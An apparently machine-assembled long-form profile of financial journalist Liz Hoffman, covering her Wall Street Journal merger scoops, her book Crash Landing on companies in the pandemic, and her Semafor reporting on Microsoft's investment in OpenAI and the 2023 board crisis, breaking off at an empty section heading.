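# Liz Hoffman's career in business journalism and her coverage of AI companies

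## From deal reporter at the Wall Street Journal to editor at Semafor

Liz Hoffman is an American financial journalist and the business and finance editor of Semafor, a news site and newsletter company that launched in October 2022. Before that, she spent about nine years at The Wall Street Journal, where she covered mergers and corporate law, and later the big banks. She also wrote *Crash Landing* (2023), a book about large companies during the pandemic. At Semafor she has also come to cover artificial intelligence companies, mainly who invests in them, on what terms, and how the spending affects the wider economy. She brought to this coverage the sources and news judgment she had developed as a deal reporter.

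Hoffman is from central Pennsylvania and graduated from Tufts University and Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, according to her Penguin Random House author biography, *Liz Hoffman*. She then worked at Law360, a legal news service, where she rose to senior reporter and covered corporate deals, finance and governance, as Ahmed (2022) reported in *WSJ's Hoffman departs for global news startup*. This was useful training for a deal reporter, because mergers are contracts and many of their problems come from the clauses.

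Hoffman joined the Journal in 2013 to cover mergers and acquisitions and later moved to investment banking, according to *Semafor hires four for business and tech news*, an article on Talking Biz News, a trade site that tracks business journalists. On the banking beat, she wrote about Goldman Sachs's attempt to attract ordinary consumers, the troubles of the world's largest venture capital fund, and the damage the coronavirus did to financial markets. Investment banks advise on mergers, so a merger reporter's sources are the people a banking reporter writes about.

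### How deal reporting works

Deal reporting is journalism about mergers, takeovers, share sales and fundraising. It often appears before the parties announce anything, and a fact that one outlet publishes before any other is called a scoop. In the weeks before a large takeover, dozens of people may know of it, including directors and executives on both sides, their bankers and lawyers, the lenders, and sometimes a losing bidder. Most have promised secrecy and will talk only if the reporter, who knows who they are, doesn't name them. The Journal usually calls these anonymous sources "people familiar with the matter".

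These people take a risk by talking, but they have reasons to do it. Advisers to a company that has received an offer may want other buyers to hear of it, since a second bidder tends to raise the price. A bidder whose offers keep being rejected by the target's board may want the target's shareholders to know what they could be paid. An executive who dislikes the deal may hope that early publicity will stop it. And a banker who expects to work on many more deals has reason to stay on good terms with the reporters who will cover them.

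A source with a reason to talk also has a reason to slant the story, so one tip is seldom enough. Reporters check it with someone who has opposing interests, ideally on the other side of the negotiation, and try to confirm each term separately: the price per share, the split between cash and stock, where the money comes from, and when the boards will vote. Before publishing, they ask both companies for comment. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had repeatedly denied merger talks while holding them, the US Supreme Court held that a false denial can violate securities law by misleading investors, while "no comment" amounts to silence. Companies in talks therefore tend to decline to comment, so a flat denial is some evidence that there are no talks.

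The wording of a deal story reflects how much the reporter could confirm. "Exploring a bid" is weaker than "in talks", which is weaker than "in advanced talks". Reporters usually add that the talks could still fall apart. Readers tend to skip that caveat, but it is part of the claim, because the story only describes where the negotiation stood on a given day.

When two public companies sign a deal, outsiders can check the reporter's work. US rules require a company to disclose a major agreement within four business days, and the document sent to shareholders before they vote normally describes the meetings that led to the deal. Talks that end privately leave no such record, so if neither company has commented, readers have only the outlet's word and its track record. Investors who bought shares because of the report may have lost money by the time the talks end. The report may even have helped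 end them, because news of a bid raises the target's share price, which makes the offer look less generous.

### Four scoops at the Journal

Talking Biz News credited Hoffman with breaking the news of four big deals: Burger King and Tim Hortons, Baker Hughes and Halliburton, Dell and EMC, and a bid for Hershey. Adweek later ran the same list in nearly the same words, even calling Hershey "her hometown corporate titan", so the two accounts probably come from a single biography and should count as one source. Axios, in *Semafor hires Liz Hoffman as business and finance editor* (2022), also credited her with Dell and EMC, and added Morgan Stanley's purchase of the online broker E*Trade. Journal stories of this kind often carried several bylines, so the credit is best treated as shared.

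On Sunday, August 24, 2014, the Journal reported that Burger King was in talks to buy Tim Hortons, the Canadian coffee and doughnut chain, and move the combined company's home to Canada, where it could expect a lower tax bill. The companies confirmed the talks within hours, and on Monday the shares of each rose by roughly a fifth. On Tuesday they announced a deal worth about $11 billion, which closed that December. The Journal's report came two days before the announcement, a long time for traders. Its more lasting contribution for other readers was the tax angle, which put the deal into a political argument already under way in Washington about American companies moving their legal homes abroad.

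Dell's purchase of EMC, a maker of data storage equipment, was larger but followed much the same course. The Journal reported the talks in early October 2015, the companies announced a price of about $67 billion on October 12, and the deal closed in September 2016.

Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two of the largest suppliers of equipment and services to oil drillers, also reached an agreement soon after the Journal reported their talks on November 13, 2014. Baker Hughes confirmed preliminary discussions the same day. On November 17 Halliburton agreed to pay $34.6 billion in cash and its own shares, and promised Baker Hughes $3.5 billion if competition authorities blocked the deal. The large fee was a sign that both sides took that risk seriously. In April 2016 the US Justice Department sued to block the merger, arguing that it would reduce competition in 23 products and services. The companies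 abandoned the deal on May 1, and Halliburton owed the fee. By then falling oil prices had lowered Halliburton's share price, reducing the value of its offer to about $28 billion.

That outcome doesn't make the original report wrong. The companies confirmed the talks and later signed a contract. But readers who took the story to mean that Halliburton would own Baker Hughes were mistaken. The $34.6 billion figure wasn't settled either, because more than half of it depended on a share price that could change.

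The Hershey bid did not get as far. On June 30, 2016, the Journal reported that Mondelez International, the maker of Oreo and Cadbury, had offered to buy the chocolate company for $107 a share, or about $23 billion, half in cash and half in stock. Hershey's shares jumped about 17 percent, to near their peak during the bid. Hershey confirmed the approach that same day and announced that its board had unanimously rejected it. Mondelez ended its pursuit on August 29, and Hershey's shares fell by more than a tenth in late trading.

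Talking Biz News overstated the case when it called Mondelez's bid for Hershey hostile. Strictly speaking, a hostile bidder bypasses the board and appeals to the shareholders. Mondelez never did, and could hardly have won that way, because a charitable trust founded by Milton Hershey held about four-fifths of the votes. The trust's control mattered most to whether the deal would happen, and it had been public for decades. The scoop revealed the letter and its price, which had been secret, but Hershey's ownership filings would have been more useful for predicting the outcome.

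In both failed deals, the scoop established the buyer, the target and the proposed price at the time, but not what a regulator or a controlling shareholder would do next. Both stories were easy to verify because the targets were listed companies that responded within the day. Private companies, including the AI developers Hoffman would later write about, have no public share price to protect and far fewer disclosure duties. A report of talks about their shares can go unconfirmed for weeks, so readers have to rely more on its unnamed sources.

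### Semafor and the Semaform

Axios reported Hoffman's move on June 9, 2022, and described her as Semafor's first star reporter hire. The startup had not yet published anything and had hired about a dozen people. Its founders were Justin Smith, who had been chief executive of Bloomberg Media until that January, and Ben Smith (no relation), who had built the newsroom at BuzzFeed and then written the media column at the New York Times. Ben Smith told Axios that Hoffman "breaks big stories and explains what they mean", and the explaining was the newer part of her job.

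The Smiths wanted to build a global news outlet for what Justin Smith called an "elite global audience" of 200 million educated English speakers, according to *Meet the Smiths* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022). They thought people were relying less on social media to find news and that newsletters could let a publisher reach readers directly. They planned to attract readers with scoops, and in their pitch to investors they called breaking news "the tip of the spear". By the launch in October 2022, they had raised $25 million and hired about sixty people, more than half of them reporters. They planned to fund the first twelve to fifteen months through advertising and sponsored events, then introduce subscriptions.

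They also promised to address readers' distrust of journalists with a format they named the Semaform, which divides an article into parts under fixed headings. "The news", or "the scoop", contains the facts. "The reporter's view" gives the writer's own analysis, "room for disagreement" presents a case against it, "the view from" adds a perspective from another place, and "notable" collects further material.

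This is a significant change for a deal reporter. The Journal's news stories didn't state the writer's opinion, though it still affected which facts came first and whom the reporter called. At Semafor, Hoffman can report that a company is in talks and then argue, a few lines down and under her own name, that the deal is a bad idea. Readers can accept her reporting without accepting her argument. The headings do less to help readers judge the facts themselves. An anonymous source is just as anonymous under "the scoop" as in an ordinary article, and the writer or an editor still chooses which opposing view to include.

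Early reactions were mixed. At least three parodies of the format appeared on the first day, and Columbia Journalism Review took them as a sign that it was too simple. Chris Roush, a journalism dean who also writes for Talking Biz News, told the magazine that apart from the presentation he saw nothing "noticeably different from everything else that is out there." That is a fair complaint about the headings, but it doesn't settle whether readers benefit from having a reporter's judgement labelled as such. If the reporter knows the bankers and has watched many deals fail, that judgement may be more useful than news of a deal two days before the press release.

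Semafor's investors and advertisers came from the business world that Hoffman's desk covers, and readers of its business scoops have reason to know that. Semafor sold advertising to large companies that wanted to improve their reputations, and its launch partners included Chevron, Verizon and Pfizer. When its climate newsletter debuted with Chevron's logo at the top, climate journalists protested and the Smiths moved the sponsor off that spot. Early investors included Jorge Paulo Lemann, a co-founder of 3G Capital, the firm that controlled Burger King when the chain bought Tim Hortons, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within a month of Semafor's launch. None of this shows that an investor or advertiser influenced a story.

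Semafor hired Hoffman to run its business and finance coverage from New York and to be its lead writer on the subject. Talking Biz News reported that the same round of hires in 2022 included Gina Chon as business and tech editor and Bradley Saacks, who had covered hedge funds for Business Insider. Hoffman also wrote the business newsletter, which Adweek called bi-weekly, and she continued to break news. Adweek's list of her Semafor scoops includes Elon Musk's search for new investors in Twitter, bonus cuts at Goldman Sachs, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

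In August 2023 the business television network CNBC made her an on-air contributor, as Ahmed (2023) reported in *CNBC hires Semafors’ Hoffman as on-air contributor*. She kept her post at Semafor. Contributors mostly comment on the day's business news, so the role gave her a second place to state her views, though without a heading to separate them from the facts.

Semafor's staff page, *Liz Hoffman*, lists her as business and finance editor. Her desk grew in June 2026, when the company hired Liz Rappaport, a former Journal features editor, as senior business editor (Roush, 2026, *Semafor hires Rappaport as senior business editor*). That October the founders called the company "a strong, profitable business" in a note to staff that they published as *Four years of Semafor* (2026).

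Besides writing, Hoffman now works on Compound Interest, a Semafor interview show. Her recent articles rely more on officials speaking on the record and less on unnamed bankers than her Journal scoops did. She wrote *IMF chief warns AI boom is masking economic fragility from oil shocks*, published on September 28, 2026, alone. *AI is an inflation problem, Fed’s Goolsbee says*, her latest dated article, was published on October 13, 2026. She wrote it with her colleague Rohan Goswami, and it is an exclusive with Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

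## Crash Landing and its account of companies in the pandemic

*Crash Landing*, which Crown published in March 2023, is a reconstructed narrative, meaning that Hoffman used interviews and documents to piece together scenes she didn't witness. It follows chief executives and investors from January 2020, when few of them were thinking about the coronavirus, through that spring's collapse and rescue to the later arguments over returning to the office. Most merger stories "are basically one fact", Hoffman said in an interview that the wealth manager Barry Ritholtz published as *Transcript* (2023), "but that fact absolutely has to be right." Her book needed thousands of facts, many of them private.

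### The collapse and the decade before it

*Crash Landing* opens in Davos, the Swiss ski town where executives and officials meet each January. At a private dinner, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin tires of hearing about climate change and tells the other guests that a Chinese city of eleven million people is in lockdown. But neither he nor most of the executives mention the virus on television. Hoffman argues that people with an excellent view of the world economy missed what was coming. One exception was the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who spent $27 million on contracts that would gain value if investors began to fear corporate defaults. Hoffman told Inside the ICE House, a podcast from the New York Stock Exchange's owner, that the contracts were worth $2.5 billion within about three weeks.

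US stocks peaked on February 19, 2020, and had lost about a third of their value by March 23. In April, US airlines carried 96 percent fewer passengers than a year earlier, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026).

More broadly, *Crash Landing* argues that companies had made themselves fragile. In Penguin Random House's (2023) summary, the pandemic set the economy on fire, but "the tinder was already there". Interest rates stayed low after the 2008 financial crisis, and companies borrowed cheaply. Many spent their cash on growth or on buying back their own shares. They also cut slack by flying fuller planes, stocking fewer parts, and using gig workers in place of employees. These choices raise profits in a normal year. But when revenue stops, a company still owes interest, rent and wages, and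 without reserves it may have only weeks to find the money.

Hoffman's main lesson for companies is that they can never have too much cash. Hilton had more than $500 million in the bank but still moved early to draw on a $1.75 billion credit line, as Datta (2023) recounts in *US Inc and the pandemic challenge*, a review in India's Business Standard. Its finance chief worried that the banks might fail before they paid out the money.

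Hoffman is more cautious about whether better habits would have saved anyone. Airlines had spent about 96 percent of their free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) on buybacks. She told Ritholtz that spending 80 percent wouldn't have saved them, and that investors would soon remove a chief executive who hoarded cash. The airlines' thin reserves therefore better explain how quickly they needed help than why they needed it.

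The rescue also makes it hard to tell which executives managed well. The federal government spent $6 trillion, which "soaks up a lot of mistakes", Hoffman said on Inside the ICE House. The book's subtitle was once "Failure and Fortune in the Pandemic Economy", but she found too little failure to justify it. She still concluded that the winners were companies that went on the offensive, such as Morgan Stanley, which made two big acquisitions. She may be right, but the rescue also protected timid companies, and it raised the price of much of what the bold ones had bought.

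### Four companies

Airbnb, the home-rental company, was preparing to list its shares when travel stopped. Hoffman chose it partly for that reason and partly because she wanted to include a younger chief executive, Brian Chesky. At the time she thought the company was finished. In April 2020 it borrowed $2 billion on expensive terms, and in May it dismissed about 1,900 people, a quarter of its staff. Bookings recovered over the summer as people rented houses they could drive to. McKinsey's *The 21st-century corporation* recounts that Airbnb went public that December, less than nine months after predictions that it might not survive. Its value passed $100 billion. IOL's *How Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky plans to conquer a post-Covid world* quotes a current or former employee who was celebrating the listing and called the stock market "thoroughly detached from reality".

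Chesky has told this story himself in *We died and were reborn*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview, where he calls a crisis "a stage" on which leaders demonstrate their values. Masters of Scale credits him with leading Airbnb through an 80 percent loss of revenue in 2020. The company's accounts show that revenue fell 72 percent in the second quarter and about 30 percent over the year, so the 80 percent figure can only describe the worst weeks.

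Hoffman follows Doug Parker of American Airlines as he seeks government money. On March 4, 2020, the airline chiefs visited the White House, mainly to get President Trump to say that flying was safe. Parker slipped away afterwards to see Mnuchin, expecting to negotiate with him before long. Two weeks later the industry was asking for $50 billion. Mnuchin wanted to lend the money, but the airlines wanted grants because loans after the September 11 attacks had left some carriers with debts they couldn't repay. The airlines were in a weak position, and Sara Nelson, the head of a flight attendants' union, told them, "Nobody likes you." On the eve of the deal they learned that the bill contained no grants. Then Democrats held it up over aid to hospitals and local governments, and when it passed, about half of the airlines' money was payroll support.

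The final terms combined both ideas. A passenger airline did not have to repay the first $100 million of payroll support, and it issued notes, a form of debt, to the Treasury for 30 percent of anything above that. It also gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. According to CBO, American received $12.8 billion over three rounds and issued $3.7 billion in notes, so it never had to repay about $9 billion. In return, it agreed to limits on layoffs and executive pay and stopped dividends and buybacks.

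The first round ran out that autumn, and American furloughed thousands of workers. Parker promised 12,000 of them a paycheck by Christmas, assuming Congress would renew the aid. In an excerpt that Hoffman (2023) ran in her newsletter, he gathers his team on December 21, unsure whether Trump will sign the new bill. He leaves the boardroom to phone Mnuchin, who reveals nothing. Parker comes back, says "Screw it", and tells his team to cut the checks. The next day Trump calls the bill a disgrace, but he signs it on December 27, renewing the aid Parker had counted on.

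Hoffman thought Ford came closer to failing than any other company she looked at. It had heavy debts and had to close its factories. On March 25 the rating agency S&P cut its bonds to junk status, which shut them out of a new Federal Reserve program to buy corporate debt. Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, called Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, which was handling the purchases, and argued that Ford was acting responsibly and that the country needed its industry. On April 9 the Fed opened the program to companies that had held an investment-grade rating on March 22. Ford sold $8 billion of bonds the following week, a record for junk-rated debt. (Hoffman, talking to Ritholtz from memory, put it at about $8.5 billion.) The call may have influenced the rule change, but the timing doesn't prove it. Other large companies had lost their investment-grade ratings in the same weeks, and the Fed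 had its own reasons to include them.

Ford's medical work began when Hackett told the White House adviser Larry Kudlow, "Who knows, maybe we'll make ventilators," and Kudlow said that would be helpful, according to Tevi Troy's review in the Washington Free Beacon. Ventilators are hard to make, but Ford built about 50,000 with GE Healthcare. It also made a simpler device to protect hospital staff, a respirator that blows filtered air into a hood, using a fan from the F-150 pickup and batteries from DeWalt power tools. Ford produced more than 40,000 of these respirators, according to Troy.

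Hoffman had expected the banks to matter more than they did. An early description of the book, still in Iowa City Public Library's catalog entry for *Crash Landing*, presented Goldman Sachs's David Solomon as the executive "blindsided by a virus in the middle of a high-stakes reinvention". The publisher later described Chesky in nearly the same words.

Goldman's worst trouble came from the market for US Treasury bonds. Banks like Goldman act as dealers, buying bonds from investors who want to sell and holding them until someone else wants to buy. In March 2020 so many investors needed cash at once that dealers couldn't absorb all the selling. Treasury prices usually rise in a panic, but this time they dropped sharply, and the Fed had to take extraordinary measures to restore order, as the Treasury's Office of Financial Research explained (OFR 2023). The Fed bought roughly $1 trillion of Treasuries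 within a month. Of the four cases, this one depended least on what the chief executive did. Solomon's own decisions were more mundane, such as sending office machines around the New York area in Ubers and private cars because traders couldn't use personal computers for work.

### How Hoffman rebuilt the scenes

The book grew out of a 9,000-word article that the Journal published in April 2020, a day-by-day account of the month when business shut down. About twenty other reporters contributed, and the article took roughly three days, Hoffman told Inside the ICE House. For the book, she had to report on industries she had never covered, including airlines, hotels and manufacturing. She looked for important stories whose participants would talk, and dropped the others. She dropped Macy's because she thought it was too early to say how the pandemic would change retail.

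Hoffman interviewed more than 100 people for *Crash Landing*. Kirkus Reviews (2022) calls them all executives, but Hoffman describes them as people with "front-row seats" to the economic damage, which could also include officials and union leaders. She told them that she would write as an omniscient narrator and would not interrupt scenes with quotes from people looking back on them. She thought that readers preferred this approach and that it was the safest way for people to speak to her.

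Crash Landing also doesn't identify who supplied each scene. Hoffman told Ritholtz that readers shouldn't assume anyone in the book had spoken to her, but when he pressed her, she said everyone had the chance and many took it. A deal story at least marks the facts that come from unnamed people. In a reconstructed scene, a line of dialogue looks the same whether it comes from the speaker, a colleague across the table or someone who heard about it later. According to Troy in the Washington Free Beacon, Hoffman admits in the book that her sources were not always in the room, so some scenes must be at least partly second-hand.

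Outsiders can check only part of Hoffman's account of Parker's Christmas gamble. Trump's video and the signing of the bill are public. Hoffman quotes a text message that Parker received when Trump signed, and her newsletter included a picture of Parker's notes on the negotiations. The account also fits CBO's employment figures, which show that American's workforce was 17 percent smaller in November than in January and mostly recovered in December. But only two people took part in the phone call with Mnuchin, and only Parker could know the thoughts that Hoffman attributes to him. Even an honest source would have already known that the gamble had worked when describing that day to her.

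Some details that can be checked against the public record are wrong. In the opening chapter, posted on Random House's *Crash Landing* page, Hoffman dates the Davos dinner to January 25, 2020. The forum ended on January 24, and the death toll she gives, 17, had passed 40 by the 25th. The American Airlines excerpt describes Kevin McCarthy as House speaker in December 2020, more than two years before he got that job. Neither mistake changes the meaning of its scene, but readers cannot check the dialogue in the same way.

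### Reviews

Reviewers mostly liked the storytelling. Publishers Weekly's 2022 review of *Crash Landing* praised its "savvy analysis and colorful reportage" and called the airline negotiations a centerpiece. Financial Pipeline, a finance website, said Hoffman had avoided heaping praise on the people who gave her access. Datta, a former editor of two Indian business magazines, found the book quick to read and useful for understanding the executives' characters, but said it looked at business through "a very narrow filter of how the CEOs behaved."

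Troy, a former deputy health secretary, admired the detail in his Washington Free Beacon review, "assuming you like that sort of thing", and gave Solomon's four shots of decaf espresso as an example. He objected to Hoffman's politics, citing her description of the Journal's editorial page as "ultraconservative". He also wanted more on the government's failures, especially the federal disease agency's failure to produce a working coronavirus test. The complaint about testing has more force than the one about a single word, even for a book about companies, because the New York Stock Exchange, one of Hoffman's subjects, couldn't safely reopen its trading floor until it had found enough tests.

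### The problem of access

Datta's criticism raises the larger problem that a writer who depends on chief executives may end up telling their version of events, with little about workers or small firms. Hoffman accepts part of this. The book covers no cruise line or meatpacker, although both industries had notorious outbreaks, and she told Ritholtz that criticism of this self-selection was "totally fair". She explains that trust takes years to build and that no reporter can develop sources at twenty companies in six months.

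That explains the gap, but it also weakens her conclusions. She said on Inside the ICE House that almost everyone she talked to was trying to do the right thing, and that almost all of them did, almost all of the time. She also said they thought they had good stories to tell. Executives with worse stories had good reason to decline. The subtitle narrows the sample further, to companies that survived. Hertz, J.C. Penney and Neiman Marcus all filed for bankruptcy in May 2020. Hoffman does cover the Paycheck Protection Program, the main federal aid for small businesses, but her main characters run large ones.

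Crash Landing also covers workers, sometimes in ways that reflect badly on executives. In the American Airlines excerpt, Hoffman reports that more than 19,000 employees had taken money from their retirement accounts, an average of $30,000 each. She says that Parker's message of thanks for the new law "bordered on pandering" and understated the pain many people had endured. Still, the excerpt describes Parker's feelings but includes no scene with a furloughed worker.

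Airline aid is a fairer test of her independence because she returned to it in a 2023 article for Semafor. She calculated that the government had spent $62 billion and could expect about $19 billion back. The officials and others she interviewed defended the program, and she agreed that the first round was necessary. She called the second debatable, partly because of the omicron variant, though omicron appeared almost a year later. She wrote that the third was "clearly a mistake" because none of the airline executives she had spoken to at the time was considering layoffs. In this case, her access to executives gave her evidence against the industry. Mercatus Center's *The 2020 Bailouts Left Airlines, the Economy, and the Federal Budget*, a critique from a free-market research group, similarly credits the first round with preventing worse travel disruption but says the later two achieved little.

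She was less skeptical of claims about the alternatives to aid. Her article quotes a former Treasury official who said that without the aid all of the airlines would have folded. But an airline can keep flying through bankruptcy, as United and Delta did in the 2000s, and CBO lists this among the options, though not for all the big carriers at once. Another option was private borrowing, which became easier after the first round of aid. Delta raised $9 billion this way in September 2020. CBO adds that some of the aid may ultimately have benefited shareholders and lenders. Bankruptcy would have wiped out the shareholders, so executives had little reason to recommend it. Workers could also have lost their jobs and part of their pensions in a bankruptcy.

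## Reporting on the financing and control of OpenAI

On January 9, 2023, Hoffman and Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, reported that Microsoft had been in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, which had released the chatbot ChatGPT six weeks earlier. The story resembled the deal scoops Hoffman had written at the Journal, except that OpenAI was a private company controlled by a nonprofit board. Readers could learn little from the price alone about what Microsoft would get for its money.

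### The Microsoft scoop

Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) reported the terms of a proposed investment in OpenAI by Microsoft and venture firms. The deal would value OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money. Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. It would then have a 49 percent stake, with another 49 percent going to other investors and 2 percent to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The amount each investor could make would be capped, and the cap would vary by investor group.

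Hoffman and Albergotti attributed all this to people familiar with the matter. They also mentioned documents sent to prospective investors in the preceding weeks, which gave a target of closing by the end of 2022. That date had already passed, and the reporters said it was unclear whether the deal was final. The documents help explain why the report was so detailed. A company raising money has to show its terms to investors who may turn it down, so more people see them than see a merger agreement. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

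Other outlets had already reported parts of Semafor's story. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in October that Microsoft was in talks to increase its stake, and The Wall Street Journal had reported the $29 billion valuation the week before. Semafor credited both and added the size of Microsoft's investment and how the profits would be split. A day later, a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023) also described an investment of as much as $10 billion, to be spread over several years. Bloomberg's report lends Semafor's some support, but both relied on unnamed sources, who may have been the same people.

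The opinion in the article is Albergotti's alone and appears under the heading "Reed's view". Daring Fireball's *Semafor* (2023), a blog post that brought the scoop to a wider technology audience, quoted from that section but attributed it to both reporters. Albergotti argued that Microsoft was risking little, because OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's cloud computing service. This was only partly right, because although Microsoft would get the money back as revenue, it would have to buy the chips and electricity and couldn't rent the same machines to anyone else.

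The case against the investment, under "room for disagreement", was that OpenAI would face fierce competition and that nobody knew how an AI company could keep rivals away. This has held up well, although Stability AI, the rival named in the article, turned out to matter much less than Google or Anthropic. The article ended with a story ChatGPT had written in the voice of a Wall Street analyst, which was less useful to readers than comments from a real analyst would have been. In the story, the investment had already gone through and produced "incredible results".

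### What the terms were worth

Microsoft needed OpenAI to earn about $13.3 billion in profit to recover $10 billion from a 75 percent share ($10 billion divided by 0.75). If the arrangement also covered the roughly $3 billion Microsoft had already invested, the required profit rose to about $17.3 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so it was far from earning either amount.

Under the reported terms, if OpenAI eventually earned $50 billion in total profit, Microsoft would collect $10 billion of the first $13.3 billion and 49 percent of the rest, or about $28 billion. A plain 49 percent share would bring in $24.5 billion. The special terms were therefore worth at most about $3.5 billion extra on a $10 billion investment, and they mattered more if OpenAI earned little. If it earned only $10 billion in total, Microsoft would get $7.5 billion instead of $4.9 billion.

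If OpenAI became very profitable, the cap would limit what Microsoft could make to $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it would have put in, according to documents for investors in the same round. Hoffman and Albergotti pointed out that venture investors hope their best bets will return 20 or 30 times their money.

The $29 billion valuation also included the new investment, so subtracting Microsoft's $10 billion leaves at most $19 billion for the existing business. Investors had bought existing OpenAI shares at a valuation of around $20 billion the year before, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft and OpenAI had probably settled the main terms before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be, which would explain why its release did not raise the valuation above the previous year's.

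The week before, the Journal had reported on a different transaction, a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders such as employees. The company normally decides who may sell and how much, but the buyers' money goes to the sellers rather than the company. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to spend Microsoft's investment on computing, research and staff.

Private companies like tender offers because employees who can't sell their valuable shares may leave for a company whose shares they can sell. These sales also give reporters one of their few sources for a share price. A valuation based on that price is rough because the buyers usually purchase a small part of the company, and it assumes that all the other shares are worth as much.

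### How the scoop compares with the later record

Microsoft announced the investment on January 23, two weeks after the scoop. It described the deal only as a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" and gave no amount, Capelouto (2023) reported for Semafor in *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI*. Headlines that day still included the $10 billion figure, among them the headline of Fortune's *It’s raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (2023).

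In its report for the quarter that ended in September 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI and had paid $11.6 billion of it. Subtracting the $3 billion from before 2023 leaves the $10 billion that Hoffman and Albergotti had reported. They had the size of the deal right, but it took years for a company filing to support it, while Hoffman's Journal scoops about Hershey and Baker Hughes were confirmed in less than a day.

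Ten months after the deal closed, OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, according to *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023). Microsoft was paying in instalments, and a significant part took the form of computing on its own servers. The original article had left open the related question of whether OpenAI's cloud spending would count toward repaying Microsoft.

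The 49 percent stake caused more confusion. By November 2023, news outlets were reporting that Microsoft owned 49 percent of OpenAI. Fortune (2023), for example, repeated this from the New York Times. In December, a Microsoft spokesman said that the company owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits. The Semafor article was partly responsible for the confusion, because it described the 49-49-2 split as reflecting "ownership of OpenAI". Microsoft had no votes, whereas an owner of 49 percent of an ordinary company has 49 percent of them.

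OpenAI replaced these terms in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. Microsoft said it held about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, and the nonprofit held about 26 percent. The reported terms had given the nonprofit 2 percent. The restructuring also removed the caps on profits, and Microsoft's shares were already worth more on paper than the $92 billion it could have made under the old limit. But Microsoft gave up some of its hold over OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

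The January article did not include OpenAI's agreement to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Leaked figures published by The Decoder, an AI news site, show payments of about $494 million in 2024 and $865 million in the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI was losing money throughout that period, so a share of its profits would have been worth nothing. *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, an article by Muppidi and Holmes in The Information, reports that the payments could have reached $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI met its revenue goals, before a newer agreement reduced them by $97 billion.

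The scoop was accurate about the amount, but that was the wrong number for estimating what Microsoft would receive. This is a common risk with leaked terms, because the documents a source has seen may describe one part of an agreement precisely and omit another.

### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and was controlled by a nonprofit board. OpenAI wanted to raise the large sums that AI research needs without giving investors a say over the technology. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

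The investors' stakes were claims on profit. The nonprofit would receive 2 percent under the terms Hoffman and Albergotti reported, but it held full governance rights, and none of the investors had a board seat (Fortune, 2023). The investors also could not easily argue that the directors had neglected their interests. Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its shareholders. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a paper by law professors, explains that OpenAI's directors instead had to serve the nonprofit's purposes, and that removing the chief executive was part of their job if they thought he was not advancing those purposes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also had no shares he could use to protect himself.

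On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft learned of the decision a minute before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned that day. Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and by Monday Microsoft had offered him and Brockman jobs. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who now regretted his part, signed their letter. Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that by Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, with a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

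The investors had no vote, but they could put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft still owed OpenAI much of the $10 billion it had committed, ran the servers that OpenAI depended on, and had the right to keep using OpenAI's existing models if the two companies fell out. It could also afford to hire OpenAI's staff. The employees had their own reason to want Altman back. In a pending tender offer, the venture firm Thrive Capital and perhaps others would buy their shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without him.

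It is hard to say how much the money explains. The law professors thought the employees' letter would have meant more if the signers hadn't stood to gain from that sale. *Harvard Law Review*, in its *Developments in the Law*, concluded that Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce had got Altman reinstated, and that OpenAI might already have drifted from its original commitments. But the directors also handled the decision badly. They had come to distrust Altman and failed to persuade the executives and employees that they were right, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a later account by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey. With the same powers, the board might have kept more of its staff if it had explained the decision better.

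These events could not have been predicted in January, but the scoop left out the fact that would matter most, that Microsoft's investment gave it no control of OpenAI. Fortune reported the next day that the nonprofit's board would continue to control OpenAI and its intellectual property. Earlier reporting on the offer for Hershey had likewise left out the trust that could refuse it.

No known article or broadcast comment by Hoffman from that November covers the crisis. Albergotti wrote Semafor's signed scoops about it and was the Semafor guest on CNBC's podcast episode *OpenAI’s Employee Revolt & Turkey Travel Tips* (2023). Another of his scoops, *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), is about LinkedIn's co-founder, who was an OpenAI director until March 2023.

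### From tech profits to borrowed money

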